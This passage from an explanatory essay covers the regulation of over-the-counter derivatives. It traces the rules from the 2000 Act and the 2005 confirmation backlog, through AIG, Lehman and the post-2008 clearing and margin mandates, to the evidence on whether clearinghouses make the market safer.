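The law professor Lynn Stout thought the Act had done something worse. Her *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011) describes an old common-law rule against "difference contracts", under which the loser simply pays the winner the change in a price. Courts would enforce such a contract if one party was hedging a real risk. If both were speculating, courts treated it as a wager, and the winner could not sue. Speculators who wanted enforceable contracts went to organised exchanges, which developed margin and clearinghouses to make sure members paid.

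The 2000 Act overrode state gambling laws for swaps between eligible parties. In Stout's view, this allowed speculation on a huge scale outside the exchanges and was the main legal cause of the 2008 crisis. Credit default swaps fit the argument best, because a buyer can collect on a company's default without having lent it money. Their notional amount rose from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to over $34 trillion five years later, according to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007).

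The old restraint had probably lost most of its force by 2000, when the Act that Stout blamed was passed. In 1989 the CFTC had protected only swaps made "in conjunction with a line of business", which sounds like Stout's hedging rule. The 1993 exemption did not include that among its main conditions, and by Born's account swaps that met those conditions were already safe from state gambling laws. *The Chicago Roller Coaster* records that OTC trading began to outgrow exchange trading by a wide margin after 1993. The Act removed the remaining legal doubt. Removing that doubt may have mattered more for credit derivatives, because they were newer and their legal status was less settled.

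The old rule would also have been a poor way to bring about clearing. It discouraged bets between speculators but left hedges alone, and a dealer whose counterparty fails loses just as much on a hedge. A change in contract law also doesn't explain why banks made and held so many bad mortgages, which caused much of the loss in 2008.

### The unsigned trades of 2005

Supervisors had more success with paperwork. Trading in credit derivatives had grown faster than back offices could process it, as swap trading had in the 1980s. Dealers faxed each confirmation to the customer, who checked it by hand against their own records, signed it and faxed it back. At the end of September 2005 the 14 largest dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, more than a month's worth, and 63,322 of them were over 90 days old.

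Hedge funds made the delays in confirming trades worse. A fund that wanted to leave a swap early could pay the original dealer a termination fee, or it could transfer its side of the contract to another firm, which was often cheaper. The standard contract required the dealer's written consent for a transfer, but many funds didn't ask for it. The dealer might find out only when a quarterly payment arrived from a firm it did not recognise. These transfers made up 13% of trading but 40% of the confirmations that were more than 30 days late.

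No dealer could stop this practice alone, because a fund it refused would take its business to a dealer that didn't object. ISDA published a standard transfer agreement in 2002, further provisions in 2003 and best-practice guidance in 2004, but the practice continued. In July 2005 the Policy Group warned in its second report that the default of a widely traded company could overwhelm the market's ability to settle, and called for an industry meeting on the backlog.

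The New York Fed summoned the 14 dealers in September, together with supervisors from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The dealers publicly committed themselves to reducing the backlog and agreed to targets. Every month they sent figures to Markit, a data company, which passed the combined totals to the supervisors. GAO reported the results for trades that had gone unconfirmed for more than 30 days:

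| End of month | Target reduction | Trades unconfirmed for over 30 days | Actual reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | – | 97,650 | – |
| January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| October 2006 | – | 5,558 | 94% |

To confirm the old trades, staff from two firms would sit in a room and compare their records until they matched. For new trades, the dealers moved to electronic confirmation, and the share of trades confirmed this way rose from 46% to 85% in thirteen months. The dealers also signed a new ISDA protocol that required anyone leaving a trade to get consent first. Some hedge funds feared that dealers would be slow to reply, so the dealers promised an answer within two hours. About 2,000 firms had signed the protocol by the end of November 2005.

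The dealers told GAO that the supervisors had been instrumental. Firms have reason to speak well of their supervisors, but the timing supports this account. ISDA had tried for three years, while the joint effort succeeded in about one, without a new law or a disaster. Only two of the dealers GAO interviewed had lost $1 million or more because of an error in the backlog, and they described the sums as immaterial. Practitioners supplied the remedy, a protocol ISDA had drafted before the New York meeting, and the supervisors got everyone to adopt it at the same time.

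The commitments were voluntary, but the supervisors had authority. Bank examiners had already told two banks that year to draw up plans for handling their trading volume. Progress towards the goal was also easy to measure, and reaching it took no profitable business away from the dealers.

The gains did not fully hold. Trading volume nearly doubled between October 2006 and March 2007, and the number of late confirmations rose to 11,940, partly because four more dealers had begun to report. The average credit backlog grew from 5.5 days' business in 2006 to 6.6 in 2007, according to *Isda AGM*. After trading surged in mid-2007, the New York Fed warned that processing problems persisted, as Finextra's *Back offices buckle under OTC volume surge* reported.

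A confirmed trade is also just as risky as an unconfirmed one if the other side fails. The supervisors had improved the market's record-keeping, including through a central database of credit derivatives that opened in November 2006, but they did not press for clearing in the same way. The New York Fed's *Over-The-Counter Derivatives* dates the dealers' commitment to expand clearing to 2009.

### Who used the clearinghouse, and who did not

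Clearing was available for some swaps throughout these years. The London Clearing House opened SwapClear, a service for interest-rate swaps between dealers, in September 1999. By December 2006 it had 20 members and had cleared $35.5 trillion of swaps, which Khan puts at nearly 40% of the interdealer market. Two years later the share was 60%, according to *SwapClear extended to buy-side clients*. So the largest dealers steadily and voluntarily adopted clearing for the product they traded most with one another.

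Central clearing remained limited before the crisis. Fung and Webb, in *Clearing and OTC Traded Derivatives*, cite an ISDA estimate that clearinghouses guaranteed only 21% of all interest-rate swaps by notional amount at the end of 2007. Pension funds, companies and other clients could not clear their swaps. LCH.Clearnet, the London Clearing House's successor, opened SwapClear to these clients in December 2009, when they held $208 trillion of interest-rate swaps (LCH.Clearnet, 2009). No clearinghouse handled privately negotiated credit default swaps before Lehman Brothers failed.

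Credit default swaps are harder to clear because their value can jump. Suppose a dealer has sold protection on $10 million of a company's bonds, and the contract is worth $200,000 to the buyer. If the company defaults overnight and its bonds fall to 40% of their face value, the dealer owes $6 million the next morning. Margin based on ordinary daily price moves would cover only a small part of that. But these jumps can't fully explain the lack of central clearing before 2008, because clearinghouses took on trades on standard indexes, which spread the risk over many companies, within months of Lehman's failure. Those trades made up 30% of the credit derivatives market in 2006.

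Cost alone was enough to keep many clients away from clearing. If a clearinghouse required 2% initial margin, the company with the $10 million swap would have $200,000 of its cash tied up. If interest rates fell far enough to make the swap worth $600,000 to the other side, the company would also have to pay that amount, possibly within a day, but would recover it only gradually through lower interest on its loan. Its bank might require neither payment and instead charge a little more for the swap.

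If a company paid for clearing, much of the benefit would go to other firms. Fung and Webb describe a model by the economists Viral Acharya and Alberto Bisin in which nobody can see a trader's total positions. Each new contract makes the trader more likely to default on its earlier ones, but the new contract's price does not reflect that. If clearing made the total visible, later counterparties could charge for the added risk. A firm that clears its own trades gets only a small part of this benefit, and firms that don't clear still gain from a safer market. This free-rider problem was stronger for clearing than it had been for the ISDA contract, which protected each pair of firms that signed it.

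Clearing some products and not others can increase a firm's exposure. Suppose dealer A owes dealer B $10 million on an interest-rate swap, and B owes A $10 million on a credit derivative. Netting reduces both debts to zero. If they move only the interest-rate swap to a clearinghouse, A must pay the clearinghouse $10 million and has an unprotected $10 million claim on B. This worried dealers in the late 1990s, but by 2007 most of the dealers that central banks interviewed said it no longer affected their decision to use SwapClear.

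Large dealers may also have doubted that they needed the protection. Fung and Webb point out that a bank might face less risk from another bank that the government would rescue than from a clearinghouse. Khan found that some dealers thought the real advantages of clearing were administrative and that they could get them elsewhere. One service, triReduce, searched many firms' books for trades that offset one another and cancelled them. *Changing post-trading arrangements for OTC derivatives* (2007), from the BIS, suggested that such cancellations and central databases could provide benefits similar to those of clearing in managing information. However, neither cancelling trades nor recording them in a central database pays anyone when a dealer fails.

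Dealers may also have resisted clearing because they profited from a market their customers couldn't see into. A client who has to worry about its counterparty's credit will prefer a big bank, and a client who has to pay a fee to leave a swap is partly captive. Clearing weakens both advantages. The termination fees that drove hedge funds to transfer their trades are some evidence of this power. In 2015 a dozen banks agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle investors' claims that they had conspired to keep credit default swaps off exchanges, but they admitted no wrongdoing, and the best-known events in the case dated from 2008 and after. Dealers certainly had a motive, but there is little direct evidence that they acted on it before the crisis, and the cost of margin and the free-rider problem would have kept most clients from clearing anyway.

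In March 2007, the central banks' Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS) judged in *New developments in clearing and settlement arrangements for OTC derivatives* that the market's infrastructure had become much stronger since 1998. But it also asked participants to work out how they would limit the disruption if a major dealer defaulted and everyone had to replace its contracts at once. The Policy Group, again led by Corrigan, went further in its third report and called for a clearinghouse, starting with credit default swaps. The report came out on 6 August 2008, less than six weeks before Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

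## What did the 2008 crisis and the mandates change?

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and the US government rescued the insurer American International Group (AIG) the next day. Both firms had large derivatives positions. A clearinghouse closed out Lehman's interest-rate swaps without a loss to any other member, while AIG's credit default swaps contributed to its need for a rescue, for which the government made $182.3 billion available. Reformers wanted to prevent another rescue like AIG's, and the clearinghouse was a model they could copy.

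### AIG's uncollateralised promises

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurer, sold credit default swaps on bundles of mortgage-backed and other debt in return for regular fees. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, called the debt "money good", meaning it would pay in full even if its market price fell temporarily. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) tracked AIG's mortgage investments and found that some had permanently lost principal.

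City Journal's *Deriving the Truth* quotes the investor Kyle Bass, who told the official inquiry into the crisis that dealers asked for initial margin only from firms whose credit they thought weaker. AIG posted none, and according to ISDA it did not routinely post daily variation margin either. If AIG had sold protection on $50 billion of debt, an initial margin of 5% would have required $2.5 billion before it collected its first fee. Without margin, it would have needed no cash until something went wrong. Many of its contracts did let buyers demand collateral if the debt lost value or AIG's credit rating fell, and both happened in 2008.

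The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, concluded that AIG failed mainly because it sold swaps without posting initial collateral, setting aside capital reserves or hedging. The Commission also found that deregulation had made those sales possible (conclusions reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

McDonald and Paulson put AIG's 2008 losses on credit default swaps at $28.6 billion, but AIG also lost about $21 billion on securities lending. It lent out bonds belonging to its life insurers, took cash as security, and invested 65% of the cash in assets sensitive to house prices and mortgage defaults. The borrowers could return the bonds and ask for their cash back, and between 12 and 30 September they demanded $24 billion, which no rule about derivatives would have prevented.

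### Lehman's $9 trillion portfolio

Lehman had 66,390 swaps at SwapClear, with a notional amount of $9 trillion. LCH.Clearnet, which ran SwapClear, declared the bank in default at 9.15 on the Monday morning. By 9.40, six traders had begun to hedge the portfolio, according to Financial News.

Speed mattered because LCH.Clearnet had only one side of each of Lehman's trades. It still owed payments to the surviving members, and any move in interest rates could increase what it owed. The traders, whom member banks had assigned in advance, made new trades that would gain when Lehman's lost. Eight days after the default, LCH.Clearnet (2008) reported that its exposure had fallen by more than 90%. It then auctioned the hedged portfolios, one for each of five currencies, to the other members, and finished on 3 October. LCH.Clearnet's *$9 trillion Lehman OTC interest rate swap default successfully resolved*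 (2008) announced that Lehman's margin had covered the whole cost, so the members' shared default fund stayed intact.

CCP Global's *The Lehman Case* calls this the most commonly cited example of a clearinghouse managing a default well. CCP Global is the clearinghouses' trade association, but the episode deserved the attention because reformers could point to an existing institution that had just used its written procedure on a very large failure.

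The contrast with AIG makes clearing look somewhat better than it is. Lehman's cleared swaps were standard contracts that other dealers could price, hedge and bid for. AIG had insured custom-made bundles of debt that few people could value by September 2008, and no clearinghouse would have accepted its contracts. Reformers could therefore require clearing for standard contracts, but they needed another rule for contracts like AIG's.

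### What the G20 promised and how lawmakers carried it out

In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed on changes to be made by the end of 2012. Firms were to put standardised contracts through clearinghouses, trade them on exchanges or electronic platforms where appropriate, and report all contracts to central databases called trade repositories. Banks would have to hold more capital against uncleared contracts. The leaders added margin requirements for uncleared contracts only in 2011, according to the New York Fed's chronology, although this measure best fitted AIG's swaps.

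The pledge covered a large part of the market. Szwarcberg-Poch and Shekar estimate in *The Reformation* that up to 70% of OTC trades were largely standardised before 2008.

The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Title VII repealed most of the exemptions that Congress had given swaps in 2000. It gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) authority over those based on a single company's securities or debt. Bank regulators set capital and margin requirements for dealers that are banks. The Act left most of the detail to these agencies, which had produced nearly 5,000 pages of derivatives rules by July 2013, as Feder notes.

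The CFTC decides which swaps firms must clear, one class at a time. It began with four kinds of interest-rate swap and some credit indexes. A firm that trades one of these without clearing it now breaks federal law, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The firm must also trade the swap on a registered platform if one offers it and the platform-trading rule covers it.

The European Union required clearing, reporting and margin under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), which took effect in August 2012. A separate law required trading on platforms. Both the American and European rules exempt most companies that only hedge, so the company with the $10 million swap would not have to clear it.

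| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | G20 leaders make their pledge |
| July 2010 | Congress passes Dodd-Frank |
| August 2012 | EMIR takes effect |
| March 2013 | First US clearing requirement begins |
| February 2014 | EU trade reporting and US platform trading become compulsory |
| June 2016 | First EU clearing requirement begins |
| September 2016 | The largest dealers start to exchange initial margin in the US, Canada and Japan |
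| February 2017 | The EU's margin rules begin |
| January 2018 | EU platform trading becomes compulsory |
| September 2022 | The last group of firms comes under the initial margin rules |

Clearing began about ten weeks after the G20's deadline in the United States and three and a half years after it in the EU. Margin requirements took longest and were not fully phased in until thirteen years after the G20's pledge. The international standard applied first to groups with more than €3 trillion of uncleared derivatives, then lowered the threshold in five steps to €8 billion.

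### A common formula for margin

Two firms with an uncleared swap must now each post initial margin to the other, once the required amount passes a threshold. The margin must cover the losses that the swap could cause over ten days in all but the worst 1% of cases. The rules include a simple table for calculating the margin, which sets it at 2% of notional for a three-year interest-rate swap and 4% for one longer than five years. But the table gives only partial credit for trades that offset one another, so large dealers using it would have had to post far more than their real risk justified.

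The rules also allow firms to use a model to calculate initial margin. If every bank had built its own, two banks would have arrived at different amounts for the same trades, and neither could have checked the other's figure. ISDA therefore wrote a common model, the Standard Initial Margin Model, in time for the first deadline in 2016.

Each firm works out how much its trades with a counterparty would gain or lose if a market rate moved by a hundredth of a percentage point, called a basis point. It multiplies that sensitivity by a risk weight, which represents a severe ten-day move. It then combines the results using correlations that ISDA has fixed in advance. For two rates with weighted sensitivities *a* and *b* and correlation *ρ*, the basic calculation is:

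margin = √(*a*² + *b*² + 2*ρab*)

Suppose a bank would lose $3,000 for each basis point that five-year rates rise, and gain $2,500 for each basis point that ten-year rates rise. If the risk weight for both is 50 basis points, the weighted sensitivities are –$150,000 and +$125,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the formula gives about $66,000. Adding the two amounts without any offset would give $275,000. (The real model has many more rates, and extra terms for options and concentrated positions.)

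The model works for the same reason as the Master Agreement. If two firms disagree, they can compare their inputs and find the difference. A small firm can buy software that calculates the same number as its dealer's. Regulators had set the duty and the level of protection, but they relied on the industry's association to make compliance practical.

ISDA, an association of the firms that pay margin, is in charge of the margin formula and recalibrates it regularly. Supervisors review the formula, and in 2024 the EU decided to have its banking authority validate it centrally.

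At the end of 2025, leading firms held $524.7 billion of initial margin and $1.0 trillion of variation margin on uncleared trades, according to ISDA. Six years earlier, the 20 largest participants had collected about $173.2 billion and $897.3 billion respectively (ISDA, *Evolution of OTC Derivatives Markets Since the Financial Crisis*, 2021). The two surveys may not cover the same firms, but initial margin, which LTCM's dealers had mostly not collected, appears to have grown much faster than variation margin.

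### How much of the market is cleared?

Unless they are adjusted, official statistics overstate the share of swaps that firms clear, because they count each cleared swap twice. When two dealers clear a swap, the clearinghouse replaces it with two contracts, one with each dealer. If dealers make ten equal swaps and clear six, those six become twelve contracts, while the other four remain single contracts. Clearinghouses are then the counterparty on 12 of the 16 contracts in the data, or 75%, although the dealers cleared only 60% of their trades.

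At the end of 2025, clearinghouses were the counterparty on 78.8% of the notional amount of interest-rate derivatives and 70.2% of credit default swaps. ISDA's adjusted estimates, which use BIS data, are lower. They are minimums, because some trades involve a clearinghouse from the start and need no adjustment. The earlier figures below use the same formula and come from *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), a study by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally.

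| Share of notional cleared | 2009 | Early 2018 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest-rate derivatives | 24% | about 60% | at least 64.9% |
| Credit default swaps | 5% | about 38% | at least 54.0% |

Most of the rise in interest-rate clearing had happened by 2018. Clearing of credit derivatives continued to catch up, although their market is much smaller than it was before the crisis.

Currency derivatives, with a notional amount of $148.7 trillion at the end of 2025, remain mostly uncleared. *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* gives two reasons. The parties usually exchange the full principal, which makes these contracts harder to clear, and much of the market already has systems that ensure neither side pays without being paid.

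### What the mandates added to what dealers had begun

Dealers had started to clear trades before anyone required it. In 2009 they promised supervisors that they would clear more, before the G20 leaders met, but by then AIG's rescue had made legislation likely.

According to the Financial Stability Board's study, by mid-2015 German dealers were clearing 90% of the new euro interest-rate swaps they traded with one another, a year before EU law required it, but only 20% of those they traded with clients. The client share had risen above 70% by mid-2017, as the mandate reached more clients.

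The European mandate seems to have mattered most for clients. Dealers knew it was coming, so it may also have influenced them before it took effect, and capital rules already favoured cleared trades.

When the Board asked what had driven the change in cleared volumes between 2012 and 2017, clearinghouses, dealers, clearing providers and clients all ranked the mandate first. Answers were more mixed on what would happen if regulators removed the clearing mandate but kept every other reform. Among dealers, 28% expected to clear less and 28% expected to clear more. Among clients, 25% expected to clear less and 16% expected to clear more. Only about 40 firms in each group answered, so the small differences mean little.

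One large asset manager's answer suggests how a mandate can lead firms to value a practice they were forced to adopt. The manager said it would probably clear less without the mandate. But it also said the rule had forced enough firms into one pool to give it more trading partners, and that this benefit far outweighed the cost. All 19 dealers who answered a question about ten-year interest-rate swaps said the cleared version was the easiest to trade. By moving many clients at once, the mandate overcame the free-rider problem that had held clearing back.

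Margin rules also encouraged clearing. No mandate covered inflation swaps or non-deliverable forwards, a type of currency contract, yet clearing of both grew fastest from about September 2016, when initial margin requirements for uncleared trades began. Firms that had to post margin either way had less reason to avoid a clearinghouse. Still, most clients cleared little without a direct requirement. In the Board's survey, 43% of clients cleared some products voluntarily, but four-fifths of those cleared less than 20% of their activity this way.

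### Coffee and Romano on laws made after a crisis

The law professors John Coffee and Roberta Romano disagree about whether legislatures should make rules this way. Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that banks usually have more political influence than taxpayers. A bank may gain or lose billions from a financial rule, so it pays lobbyists to follow every clause. Taxpayers have more at stake in total but very little each, so they seldom organise. Only a crisis makes enough of them angry to overcome the banks' opposition. Once the public loses interest, the industry returns to the agencies, the courts and the committees that set regulators' budgets, and the rules weaken until the next crisis. Coffee therefore thinks reformers should pass as much as they can while they have the votes.

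Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same pattern. Legislators who act in a crisis do not yet know what caused it, so they adopt proposals already in circulation, whether or not these fit the problem. The American system makes the mistakes hard to correct, because so many people must agree to a repeal. Romano would have such laws expire after a fixed period unless the legislature renews them, and would let regulators grant exemptions so that they can learn from experiments. Coffee objects that an expiry date would help the industry most, since it would only have to block a renewal after the public had stopped watching.

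Romano is right that Congress acted before the facts were established. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in January 2011, six months after Dodd-Frank passed, and its members still disagreed. Peter Wallison wrote in a dissent that the Commission had found no evidence that unregulated derivatives were a significant cause of the crisis (PropertyCasualty360, 2011). The Cato Institute likewise attributes most of the crisis losses to borrowing and mortgage investments outside derivatives, with AIG as the only significant exception. Title VII also did not address AIG's securities lending.

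Clearing is a weaker example of legislating in ignorance. Legislators took a proposal already in circulation, but SwapClear had just shown that clearing could work, and the industry's Policy Group had already called for more of it. Trading has also remained active under the rules. Interest-rate derivatives trading reported in the United States reached $318.5 trillion in the first half of 2026, up 27.3% from a year earlier, according to ISDA's *SwapsInfo First Half of 2026 and the Second Quarter of 2026 Review* (2026).

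The requirement for banks to move some of their swaps business into separate affiliates fits Romano's account better, because senators added it late and several regulators thought it would do more harm than good. It also supports Coffee's account, because Congress repealed most of it in December 2014 using language close to an earlier bill that Citigroup's lobbyists had largely drafted, according to The New York Times. The repeal was part of a spending bill needed to keep the government open.

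Other changes fit Coffee's prediction of gradual erosion. The Treasury exempted most currency swaps and forwards from the clearing mandate in 2012. A firm could deal up to $8 billion of swaps a year before it had to register. The CFTC had planned to lower that threshold to $3 billion, but dropped the plan in 2018. In 2020 American bank regulators largely ended the requirement for initial margin between affiliates of the same banking group. Even AIG, which regulators had designated as systemically important in 2013, persuaded them to lift the designation in 2017.

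Delays are harder to interpret. The EU first exempted pension funds from clearing for three years, then extended the exemption until 2023. Pension funds hold little spare cash, which clearinghouses require for variation margin, and nobody had found a good solution. In 2018 the Financial Stability Board still expected the margin rules to reach their last group of firms in 2020. Regulators then split that group in two because so many small firms would have needed new contracts at once, and added a year when the Covid-19 pandemic began. Lobbyists asked for both changes, but had a reasonable case.

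Some exemptions also make sense on their merits. Two-thirds of the clients in the Board's survey had trouble opening or keeping a clearing account, and small firms faced minimum fees that their few trades could hardly justify. The Board judged that clearing by small firms would do less for financial stability than clearing by large ones. When the EU exempted small financial firms from clearing in 2019, it was arguably correcting a rule that had reached too far. Romano wanted legislatures to be able to make such corrections, and the EU did so through a scheduled review, without letting the law expire.

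The central requirements have lasted better than Coffee's theory suggests. Clearing rates rose even as legislators and regulators loosened related rules. Firms had already paid for the systems, and the easiest trading had moved to cleared swaps, so the largest dealers had little reason to fight for repeal. Most of the rules that weakened imposed a continuing cost on an organised group and gave it little in return.

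Since 2025, the EU has also required its larger users of euro interest-rate swaps to keep an active account at a clearinghouse inside the EU, because officials dislike depending on London. The rule has moved little clearing out of London. The share of euro swaps at Eurex, the main EU clearinghouse, fell by 0.8 percentage points to 12.4% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clarus' *Rates derivatives CCP shares show mixed Q2 dynamics* (2026), and LCH in London had the rest. Firms prefer to clear where they can net against their existing trades, and the rule requires too little of them to change that.

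An expiry date would probably have been bad for Title VII. If Congress had set a six-year limit, the law would have lapsed in July 2016, two months before the first dealers had to exchange initial margin. Legislators would have had to vote on renewing the main American protection against another AIG before they had seen it work.

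## Do clearing and margin make the market safer?

Clearinghouses now guarantee most interest-rate swaps, and firms hold far more initial margin than they did before 2008. This shows that the rules changed behaviour, but it doesn't prove the market is safer. A clearinghouse can run short of money, and margin protects the firm that receives it but leaves the firm that pays it with less cash. Past episodes in which clearinghouse members failed or prices jumped are better evidence of whether the market is safer.

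### What a clearinghouse does when a member fails

When a member misses a margin call, the clearinghouse still has to pay the members on the winning side. It must declare the member in default before it can use the money set aside for losses, according to *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), a BIS study. It then takes over the member's positions, makes new trades that offset most of the risk, tries to move the member's clients to other firms, and auctions the rest to the remaining members. If the portfolio is losing money, it goes to the firm that asks for the smallest payment to take it on.

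LCH.Clearnet closed out Lehman's swaps this way and used only about a third of Lehman's margin, according to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). If another failure went worse and cost the clearinghouse $100 million, the default waterfall would determine whose money was used first to cover the loss.

| Layer, in order of use | Who paid it in | Loss covered | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
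| Initial margin | The failed member | $70 million | $30 million |
| Failed member's share of the default fund | The failed member | $10 million | $20 million |
| Clearinghouse's own capital | The clearinghouse's owners | $5 million | $15 million |
| Other members' shares of the default fund | The survivors | $15 million | None |

Two firms that trade without a clearinghouse have only the first of these layers between them. The order of the layers also affects how members behave before a default, because a failed member's own money covers the first $80 million. Larger or more concentrated positions need more margin, so members must put up more of their own money as they take more risk. This also gives them a reason to prefer a clearinghouse that requires less margin.

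The clearinghouse loses all of its $5 million before the surviving members lose anything, which gives its owners a reason to set margin high enough. But $5 million is small compared with the fees that lower margin requirements might bring in every day. Having this money at risk also gives the clearinghouse a reason to delay declaring a default. Until it does, it keeps its capital and reputation, and the member may still find the money. The BIS study bases its account of this incentive on a French commodities clearinghouse that failed after it put off collecting margin from a struggling member in 1974.

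The surviving members have a reason to watch whom the clearinghouse admits and to bid seriously in the auction. If the best bid is $5 million worse than it should have been, their fund pays another $5 million. Each member's own incentive is weaker, since one that supplied a tenth of the fund bears only $500,000 of that.

If the loss were $112 million, the money paid in beforehand would cover all but $12 million. The clearinghouse could ask the surviving members for more cash or keep part of what it owed to members whose trades had gained. If those gains came to $48 million, it could cut each member's gain by a quarter and pay out $36 million. ISDA recommends this method for the end of the waterfall. Researchers have studied margin, fund sizes and auctions closely, but *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) notes that they have discussed this last stage mostly qualitatively. This stage remains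 unproven because no large swaps clearinghouse has had to rely on it.

### When clearing one product increases exposure

Clearing one product and not another can also undo existing netting between two dealers. Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when that loss outweighs the benefit of netting across many dealers.

In their model, *N* dealers trade *K* classes of derivative with one another. The future value of each pair's contracts in each class is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. A dealer is exposed to a counterparty only when the net value of their contracts is positive for the dealer, so its average exposure is the standard deviation of that net value divided by √(2π). The comparison can leave out the factor *σ*/√(2π) because every term shares it.

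Without clearing, a dealer nets *K* classes with each of *N* – 1 counterparties:

exposure before = (*N* – 1)√*K*

If everyone clears one class, the dealer nets the other *K* – 1 classes with each counterparty and has a single net position with the clearinghouse:

exposure after = (*N* – 1)√(*K* – 1) + √(*N* – 1)

The second figure is smaller only if

*K* < *N*² / (4(*N* – 1))

With four classes, clearing one of them reduces average exposure in the model only if there are at least 15 dealers. Average exposure rises from 18 to about 18.6 with ten dealers and falls only from 28 to 27.99 with 15. Clearing all four classes would help the ten dealers much more, cutting their exposure to 12 with a separate clearinghouse for each class and to 6 with a single clearinghouse, which is the safest arrangement in the model but also the most concentrated.

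The formula makes the strong assumptions that all the classes are equally risky, that no two of them tend to move together, and that the dealers are all alike. It counts exposure before subtracting any margin, and it treats a dollar owed by a clearinghouse as no safer than a dollar owed by a dealer.

Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, relaxed the first two assumptions. They used BIS data on the market value of each class of derivative in June 2010 and asked how many members a clearinghouse for credit derivatives would need to reduce average exposure.

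| Risk of credit derivatives, per dollar of exposure | Correlation between classes | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other classes | 0 | 461 |
| Three times as high | 0 | 54 |
| Three times as high | 10% | 17 |
| Twice as high | 20% | 11 |

The first answer, 461 dealers, is so high because credit derivatives made up only about 7% of the total, so clearing them did little to reduce exposure. If they are riskier per dollar than other derivatives, clearing them removes more exposure. If the classes tend to rise and fall together, netting one against another reduces exposure little, so little is lost by clearing them separately. Cont and Kokholm concluded that clearing does reduce exposure between dealers under realistic assumptions, and that adding credit derivatives helps even when interest-rate swaps are already cleared. But their threshold of 11 to 17 dealers is close to the number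 of large dealers in the market, so even after the drop from 461, their conclusion has limited room for error.

Average exposure may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* extends the model to networks in which some dealers have many more connections than others. In some of these, clearing raises average exposure but makes it vary less, a trade-off that a supervisor worried mainly about rare disasters might reasonably accept.

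More recent work looks at which banks clear their trades as well as which trades they clear. Suppose bank A owes bank D $3 million and D owes A $2 million, so that D has $1 million at risk. If they clear only the $2 million debt, it no longer offsets the other, and D has $3 million at risk. D’Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing*, found signs of uneven clearing in the United States. Cleared exposures had been stable since 2015 at the largest banks but had doubled, on average, at the others. The largest banks' share of all cleared derivatives fell from over 95% in 2019 to less than 80% at the end of 2022.

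The paper also found, using confidential data on the six largest banks, that circles of debt among them had survived the reforms. It concluded that a chain of failures among these banks has become less likely to start, but could spread further if it did. The finding about spread depends on a model in which banks post no margin to one another. The largest banks now have to exchange margin, which should reduce the spread.

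### What prices and trading records show

*Clearing Markets and Client Clearing Services* (Gadgil, Lumsdaine and Paddrik, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that clearing limits the build-up of outstanding contracts. It uses confidential records of credit default swaps traded by 33 dealers and 1,885 clients between 2010 and 2022. Firms can choose whether to clear swaps on a single company, so the study could compare cleared and uncleared trades. When a dealer cleared none of its trades on a company in a given week, each extra dollar of trading added about six cents to its outstanding contracts, compared with about three cents when it cleared all of them. The comparison allows for differences between dealers, weeks and companies, but dealers may still have chosen to clear the trades that were easiest to offset.

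Prices provide a less direct test. Protection against a company's default should cost more if the buyer is confident that the seller will pay. *The impact of central clearing on counterparty risk, liquidity, and trading* (Loon and Zhong, 2014) studied credit default swaps that dealers had begun to clear voluntarily. The price of protection rose around the time clearing began, and it became less sensitive to the dealers' own credit risk. *The Impact of Central Clearing on the Market* (2018) compared companies whose swaps were cleared with similar companies whose swaps were not. It also found a price rise, which was not explained by changes in trading activity or in the companies' default risk.

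By contrast, Du, Gadgil and colleagues (2015) found that cleared trades were cheaper and that counterparty risk had no visible effect on prices. Firms instead managed that risk by avoiding weak dealers. Gadgil, Lumsdaine and Paddrik studied more than 600,000 trades between dealers and clients, and also found that clients got modestly better prices on cleared trades, whether they were buying or selling protection.

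These results may be compatible. The earlier studies followed a company's swaps as clearing was introduced, while the 2026 study compared cleared and uncleared trades in the same contract on the same day. Clearing could make protection more valuable overall while saving dealers enough capital and margin to offer a discount. But at most, prices show that traders trust the clearinghouse, and they may trust it because they expect a government to rescue it.

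In a broader evaluation in 2018, the Financial Stability Board used 118 survey responses, cost estimates from 21 large dealers and trade records from two jurisdictions. It concluded that the capital, margin and clearing rules together gave dealers and their more active clients good reason to clear, and that this was meaningful progress towards stability. But the evaluation was mainly about incentives, and the Board could not observe how the system would cope with a large default.

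Smaller firms have benefited less. A client whose trades all go in the same direction has little to net. Of the 1,289 clients in the 2026 study that traded swaps on single companies, only 291 ever cleared one. When the margin rules made uncleared trades more expensive, many clients left that market altogether. A firm that stops hedging no longer faces counterparty risk, but it still bears the risk it wanted to hedge.

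### One trader's default at Nasdaq Clearing

The clearest recent test of a waterfall came from exchange-traded electricity futures. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, was a member of the Swedish clearinghouse Nasdaq Clearing in his own right. He had bet that the gap between German and Nordic power prices would narrow, but weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy widened it. On 10 September 2018 he failed to pay a margin call in full, and the clearinghouse declared him in default the next morning.

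Only four other members took part in the auction. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this from its own capital, and the remaining €107 million came from the other members' €166 million fund. They lost nearly two-thirds of the fund covering the losses of a trader most of them had probably never dealt with.

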